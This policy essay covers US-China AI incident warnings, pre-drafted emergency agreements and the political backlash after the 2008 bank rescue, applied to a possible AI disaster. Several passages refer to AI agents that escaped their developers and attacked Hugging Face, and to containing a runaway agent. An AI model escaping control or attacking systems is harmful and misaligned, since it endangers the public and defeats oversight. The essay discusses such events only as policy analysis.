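Some technical measures work without matching laws. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked computers and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. According to Chatham House, an independent researcher stopped it that evening by buying a domain name, which required no agreement between governments. It was lucky that the software had such a simple weakness, but sharing technical evidence between experts would make such finds more likely and would require much less of rival states than a joint pause.

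### The American and Chinese incident channel

After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where China writes "AI". The governments promised another exchange by or in November.

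Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the United States, said in November that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no one had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

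Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump then announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the two had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The same week, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

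In *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the Taiwanese outlet UDN gave November 27 as the date of the next dialogue. A week after that date, neither government appeared to have published an account of it.

The channel also depends on a strained trade relationship, because the dialogue takes place within the trade talks. The current truce expires on January 10, 2027. On November 25 Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20 percent on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Nine days earlier the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's remote use of advanced chips. If the trade talks broke down, the people who run the AI dialogue might stop speaking when they most needed to.

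The American and Chinese militaries have a sturdier arrangement. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they met in Hawaii in May and Shanghai in November under a 1998 maritime safety agreement, and that a separate group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3. But even established contacts can fail. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

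A warning channel is also limited by what a government knows. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20, a week after it ended. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Washington could not have warned Beijing any sooner. Quick reporting by domestic companies would therefore improve the channel as much as diplomacy would.

Officials may hesitate to send a warning because doing so means admitting a failure and could reveal a weakness the other side could exploit. They could reduce that risk by limiting the first message to what the recipient needs for defense, such as the addresses an agent is attacking from, and leaving out how the agent escaped. The two governments could also agree that a warning is not an admission of legal responsibility.

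### Agreements drafted before the disputes are settled

Chatham House proposes that governments write "off-the-shelf" agreements now and activate them when a crisis comes. Governments would settle the scope, main obligations, vocabulary and general approach to compliance when drafting, and leave the hardest questions about enforcement and burden-sharing until they decide to bring the agreement into force. The agreements would come in separable parts, so that officials could use the part on biological weapons, for example, without the rest. Crossing a red line agreed in advance would trigger particular steps, such as reporting a threat.

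The paper's example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which cut the use of HFCs, refrigerants that warm the climate. A full draft existed years before governments were ready to adopt it, and informal talks let officials explore ideas without committing their countries.

Kigali is a weak precedent for an emergency because the agreement took about seven years to negotiate and did not take effect until 2019. Also, no country expected HFCs to give it a military advantage. The Fed's swap lines are a better precedent. Lawyers had settled the contracts in December 2007, so the Fed could remove the limits on the lines within days in October 2008. This supports the proposal, but the central banks had no dispute to postpone.

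The disputes Chatham House would postpone are the ones that could matter most in an emergency. If an agreement requires both countries to contain a runaway agent but doesn't specify who may check, either government could falsely claim to have done so. Deferring enforcement makes more sense for promises the other side can verify itself, such as answering a call within an hour or sending the addresses of attacking machines, than for a promise to stop training.

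A draft can also go out of date. A red line based on what models could do in early 2026 might have been meaningless by the autumn, so officials would have to revise the technical parts every few months, even when there is no emergency. Chatham House's proposal allows for such amendments.

The evidence for the proposals is thin, coming mainly from three past crises and interviews. The paper also focuses more on lasting rules after a crisis than on the first hours, and it acknowledges that even a terrible crisis may produce no cooperation. It argues that during the COVID-19 pandemic, governments fought over the disease's origin and hoarded vaccines. An AI incident between the United States and China could easily go the same way, because investigators may need weeks to determine whether an attack was an accident.

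Chatham House suggests forming rapid-response teams of technical experts first among allies who already share intelligence. This is realistic, and such a team might have helped after Irregular's faulty tests, which involved four American developers. But it would have no access to a Chinese developer's records, and countries outside the alliance would have to live with decisions they had no part in. Chatham House makes the same criticism of 2008, when poorer countries suffered from the crisis but had little say in the rules that followed.

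American and Chinese officials could test the idea with little effort through their existing channel. They could name the people who answer at night, agree on a one-page form for a first warning, and send test messages every day. Washington and Moscow have had a direct line since 1963, and its operators exchange test messages every hour. None of this requires American and Chinese officials to settle their arguments over chips, Taiwan or who should lead in AI. If a test was missed, both sides would know the line was dead before they needed it.

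## Political backlash after a rescue

After an emergency ends, voters may resent the rescue as much as the crisis. In a political backlash, voters or legislators punish the officials who ran the response or take away the powers they used, which limits what officials can do in the next emergency.

Disagreement during an emergency can improve the response, as Sheila Bair's resistance to a broad guarantee of bank debt did in October 2008. But legislators who expect a backlash may vote against a rescue before the emergency is over.

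### From the first vote to the AIG bonuses

On Monday, September 29, 2008, the House of Representatives rejected the $700 billion rescue bill by 228 votes to 205. The election was five weeks away, and most members in close races voted no. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell almost 9 percent that day. On Wednesday the Senate passed a new version that added tax breaks and raised the limit on deposit insurance to $250,000. The House approved it on Friday, October 3, by 263 to 171.

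The market's fall probably changed some of those votes, though the tax breaks may have changed others. The fall gave the bill's supporters a rare chance to point to what refusing to act might cost. But share prices fell even further in the week after the law passed, so investors were worried about much more than the vote.

The angriest reaction came in March 2009, when AIG paid about $165 million in retention bonuses to employees of its Financial Products unit, which had sold the credit default swaps that brought the company down. The bonuses came to about a thousandth of the more than $170 billion the government had committed to AIG by then. AIG had promised them in contracts signed before the government stepped in. Edward Liddy, whom the government had brought in to run the company for a dollar a year, said AIG was legally bound to pay and needed these employees to unwind the unit's remaining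 trades.

Some AIG employees received death threats over their bonuses. On March 19, 2009, the House voted 328 to 93 to tax bonuses at firms that had received large bailouts at 90 percent, but the Senate never voted on the bill. Some AIG employees gave their bonus money back.

Liddy had a point, because few people outside the unit understood its trades. But without the rescue, AIG would have gone bankrupt and its employees would probably not have received their bonuses in full. The Fed could have required AIG to renegotiate the contracts as a condition of the September loan, when AIG had almost no choice but to agree.

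In May 2010, Utah Republicans refused to renominate Senator Bob Bennett, who had voted for the $700 billion rescue fund, the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Delegates at the party's convention chanted "TARP". That July, Congress passed a law that cut the program's ceiling to $475 billion, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2016). The same law narrowed the emergency powers of the Fed and the FDIC.

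### What the rescue cost and who gained

Many voters believed that the rescue had enriched bankers at the public's expense. They overestimated the cost, at least for TARP. In April 2009, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected the program to lose $356 billion, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's Latest Estimate of TARP*. CBO's final report (2024) put the loss at $31 billion on $444 billion spent.

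| Main uses of the money | Spent | Result for taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| Buying shares in banks | $205 billion | Gain of $16 billion |
| Extra help for Citigroup and Bank of America | $40 billion | Gain of $8 billion |
| AIG | $68 billion | Loss of $15 billion |
| Car companies | $80 billion | Loss of $12 billion |
| Help for homeowners | $31 billion | Loss of $31 billion |

The program lost the most money on homeowners because most of their aid was grants that nobody had to repay, so the loss does not mean that it favored them. Its profit on the banks does not prove that they paid a fair price.

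Suppose a bank owes its bondholders 100, and its assets are equally likely to end up worth 120 or 80. The government buys new preference shares for 20. These rank behind the bonds, and the bank will pay back 21 if it can.

| | If the assets are worth 120 | If they are worth 80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bondholders receive, without the rescue | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Bondholders receive, with the rescue | 100 | 100 | 100 |
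| Government's profit or loss | +1 | −20 | −9.5 |

The bonds are worth 10 more as soon as the government announces the purchase. If the assets turn out well, the government gets its money back with a small profit, and its final accounts don't show the 10 it gave the bondholders by protecting them against the bad outcome. It could have charged more for that protection.

On October 13, 2008, the Treasury announced that it would put $125 billion into the largest banks, and the FDIC offered to guarantee their new debt. In *Paulson's Gift*, Veronesi and Zingales (2009) estimated who gained, using the price of insuring each bank's debt against default. To allow for other news, they compared the changes in this price from the Friday before the announcement to the Tuesday after with those at GE Capital, a large finance company outside the plan.

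The banks' bondholders gained about $120 billion. Ordinary shareholders lost about $3 billion overall, but results varied widely between banks. *Paulson's Gift*, a summary from Chicago Booth, where Veronesi and Zingales teach, reports that JPMorgan's shareholders lost $34 billion while Citigroup's and Goldman Sachs's gained roughly $8 billion each. The government paid $125 billion for shares and warrants that Veronesi and Zingales valued at $89 billion to $112 billion, and the debt guarantee cost about another $11 billion. After adjusting for changes to deposit insurance, they estimate that the rescue cost taxpayers between $21 billion and $44 billion.

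The banks' debt and shares together gained about $130 billion, so the plan created value as well as transferring it. Most of the new value went to the banks that seemed closest to a run. Veronesi and Zingales measured this danger by comparing a bank's chance of defaulting within a year with its chance of defaulting in the following year if it survived. When the first chance is higher, investors are probably worried about a run.

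The finding that the plan created value is less certain than it looks. An early version of Veronesi and Zingales's *Paulson's Gift* (2008) concluded that it created none. The later version's estimate of the gain was almost the same, but its estimate of the cost was about $90 billion lower. The study also covered only ten banks, and it could not separate the American plan's effects on the wider economy from those of the European rescues announced the same weekend.

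Deborah Lucas (2018), an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that TARP cost $90 billion, much more than CBO did. She used fair value, roughly what a private investor would have charged to take the same risks, whereas CBO's final figure reflects how the investments turned out. She put the cost of all the bailouts at $498 billion, including $311 billion for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. She found that the biggest direct beneficiaries were unsecured creditors of large financial firms.

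The government could have asked for better terms. Three weeks earlier, the investor Warren Buffett had bought similar shares in Goldman Sachs that paid him 10 percent a year, while the Treasury accepted 5 percent. According to Chicago Booth, Buffett's terms would have given taxpayers 30 to 40 percent of the value the plan created, at no cost. But Buffett only had to persuade Goldman, while Paulson wanted strong banks to sign along with weak ones so that taking the money would not mark a bank as weak.

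The rescue was therefore unfair, mostly because of how much bondholders gained. They gained about 700 times as much as the $165 million in bonuses that people were angry about, but few people noticed. Some of the bondholders were pension funds and insurers, so ordinary savers got part of the money too.

### How people vote after a financial crisis

In *Going to Extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) compared the results of 827 national elections in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014 with the dates of 103 financial crises. They could classify extreme parties reliably only from 1919 onward. Far-right parties won about 6 percent of the vote on average in the five years before a crisis and about 10 percent in the five years after. Far-left parties did not gain significantly.

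In another test, which controlled for economic growth and inflation, the far-right share was 4.9 percentage points higher in the years after a crisis than in all other years. The plausible range is wide, from almost zero to more than nine points. The estimate for the period since 1950 is smaller, at 3.8 points, but much more precise. The pattern held when the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis were excluded.

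*The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), by the same economists, reports that most of these effects disappeared within ten years, although parliaments still had more parties. Governments also lost votes and street protests more than doubled in the first five years after a crisis, when a country might most need to pass difficult laws.

Ordinary recessions had little effect of this kind, and even very deep recessions without a banking crisis had much less effect than financial crises. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters excuse a downturn caused by a war or an oil shock but see a financial crisis as the result of policy failure and favoritism. They also mention unpopular bailouts as a possible cause. Their study cannot show how much of the reaction was to bailouts, because governments rescued banks in most of these crises. It also counts votes by party, so it would mostly miss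 a movement like the Tea Party, which worked inside the Republican Party.

### Proving that a disaster would have happened

When a rescue works, voters see what it cost but not the disaster it may have prevented. Paulson could not prove that the disaster would have happened, and estimates like those of Veronesi and Zingales come out a year later and persuade few voters. Officials can still try to make a rescue easier to accept.

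Governments can impose visible penalties on the firms they rescue, but these may not prevent a backlash. The US government took almost 80 percent of AIG and replaced its chief executive, yet the company's bonuses still caused outrage because the people who received them had not been punished. Harsh terms can also discourage firms from accepting help in time.

Relief for households is another answer to the backlash. GAO reports that TARP's housing programs helped more than 3.3 million homeowners, at an average cost of roughly $9,500 each. The help was slow to arrive, and it also caused a backlash. In February 2009, the day after President Obama announced a mortgage plan, the television commentator Rick Santelli complained on air about having to pay for his neighbors' mortgages and called for a "Chicago Tea Party".

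Officials can also publish the terms early. Six months after the Fed's loan, the public learned in a single weekend about AIG's bonuses and about the banks it had paid in full. Publishing the bonus contracts in September would still have angered people, but it would have left time to renegotiate. Early publication works better for pay and prices than for the names of weak firms, whose creditors might run.

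Officials in an AI emergency might be able to show more of what they had prevented. Nobody can rerun September 2008 without the rescue, but engineers could restart a copy of a stopped agent on an isolated network and watch what it did when nobody interfered. This would be better evidence than Paulson had, although the agent might behave differently the second time and engineers could not learn from a simulated hospital how many patients would have died.

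### When the rescuer may have caused the emergency

AIG's traders were the people best able to clean up after AIG's trades, and the same could be true of an AI developer's engineers after an accident. If the government paid them for several weeks of emergency work, the payments could look like the AIG bonuses, even if the work was essential. Officials could avoid some of the backlash by publishing the pay rates on the first day and making the developer cover the cost.

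A developer would find it hard to call an AI emergency an excusable accident. Anthropic's chief executive has publicly predicted one, and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that the company listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its public share offering. If Funke and colleagues are right about why financial crises make voters so angry, voters would probably react even more strongly to a disaster that a company had warned about and then caused. The company could reply that it had asked for rules and officials had refused to make them.

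Senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe, Axios reported in October 2026 (reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”*, 2026). They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said its exercises did not treat any scenario as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

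Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, calling Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents "far-fetched".

The executives' planning is mostly about Congress. They think regulation cannot pass now, but they want to influence the laws legislators would turn to after a disaster. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* describes this as briefing Congress before anyone writes laws in anger. Some early briefing would help legislators, because the Treasury's hurried request in 2008 included a clause barring court review that nobody had time to think through. But the companies also have an obvious interest in laws that limit their liability or burden their smaller competitors. They could reduce suspicion about their motives by publishing their proposals now, while critics have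 time to respond.

Some of those critics want laws ready as well. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) called in April for legislation "ready to pass the moment the political window opens".

Legislators would also have to decide whom to blame, and the first reports could mislead them. The security firm CrowdStrike, as cited by Ya Libnan, says a hacker who recently attacked South Korean financial firms used Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, and asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. Digital Trends blamed the attack on "rogue AI agents." A law about agents that escape their developers would not have stopped a person using freely available models.

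### What Democrats want and when to call an emergency

AI companies would enter such a crisis with little goodwill. In a March NBC News poll of 1,000 voters, only 26 percent viewed AI positively, according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026). Opinion may have changed since then, as the public heard about the attack on Hugging Face months after the poll. Several chief executives told Axios that they feared a "ban AI" movement before the 2028 election.

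Before the November elections, the companies' planners assumed that Democrats would gain power and move quickly against AI, but expected the party to be divided. Its members do want different things. Ted Lieu, one of the party's leaders in the House, has a Republican partner for his shutdown bill. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants much more. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, she wrote that Democrats' top priorities "on day 1" should be a pause on advanced AI development, regulation of the industry and a ban on artificial superintelligence.

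Ansari is an original sponsor of the bill that Casar introduced in the House and Sanders in the Senate. It would halt work on any system whose training takes at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. People who recklessly broke some of its provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. A president could prolong the pause for years by leaving the department's jobs empty.

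The planners also doubted that Congress could act well. They thought many members did not understand AI, that slowing data center construction could damage an already fragile economy, and that nobody could recall the open-weight models already in circulation. A Democratic aide was more hopeful and told Axios that the parties had cooperated in 2008 and during the pandemic. The 2008 example offers limited support, since the House first rejected the rescue and later turned against the companies that received it.

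The Cato Institute fears that politicians will declare an emergency too soon. In objecting to Sanders's speech in December, it compared the current alarm with earlier fears about the Y2K computer bug and about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 as too dangerous to release in full. Cato also argued that precaution has drawbacks, because AI already helps find hazards at work sites and cooling towers that may harbor the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease.

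GPT-2 is a good example of a false alarm. OpenAI withheld the full model at first, then published it nine months later, and little harm followed. Y2K is a less clear example. Little went wrong on January 1, 2000, but that may be because companies and governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software. Italy and some other countries that had done much less also had few failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, but not that all of it was.

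Sanders told the Senate that he "would be rather safe than sorry". That is a reasonable argument for a short, narrow measure that officials can reverse, such as suspending one product for three days. It is a weaker argument for an open-ended emergency, because if the feared harm never came, voters would remember the disruption and might doubt the next warning.
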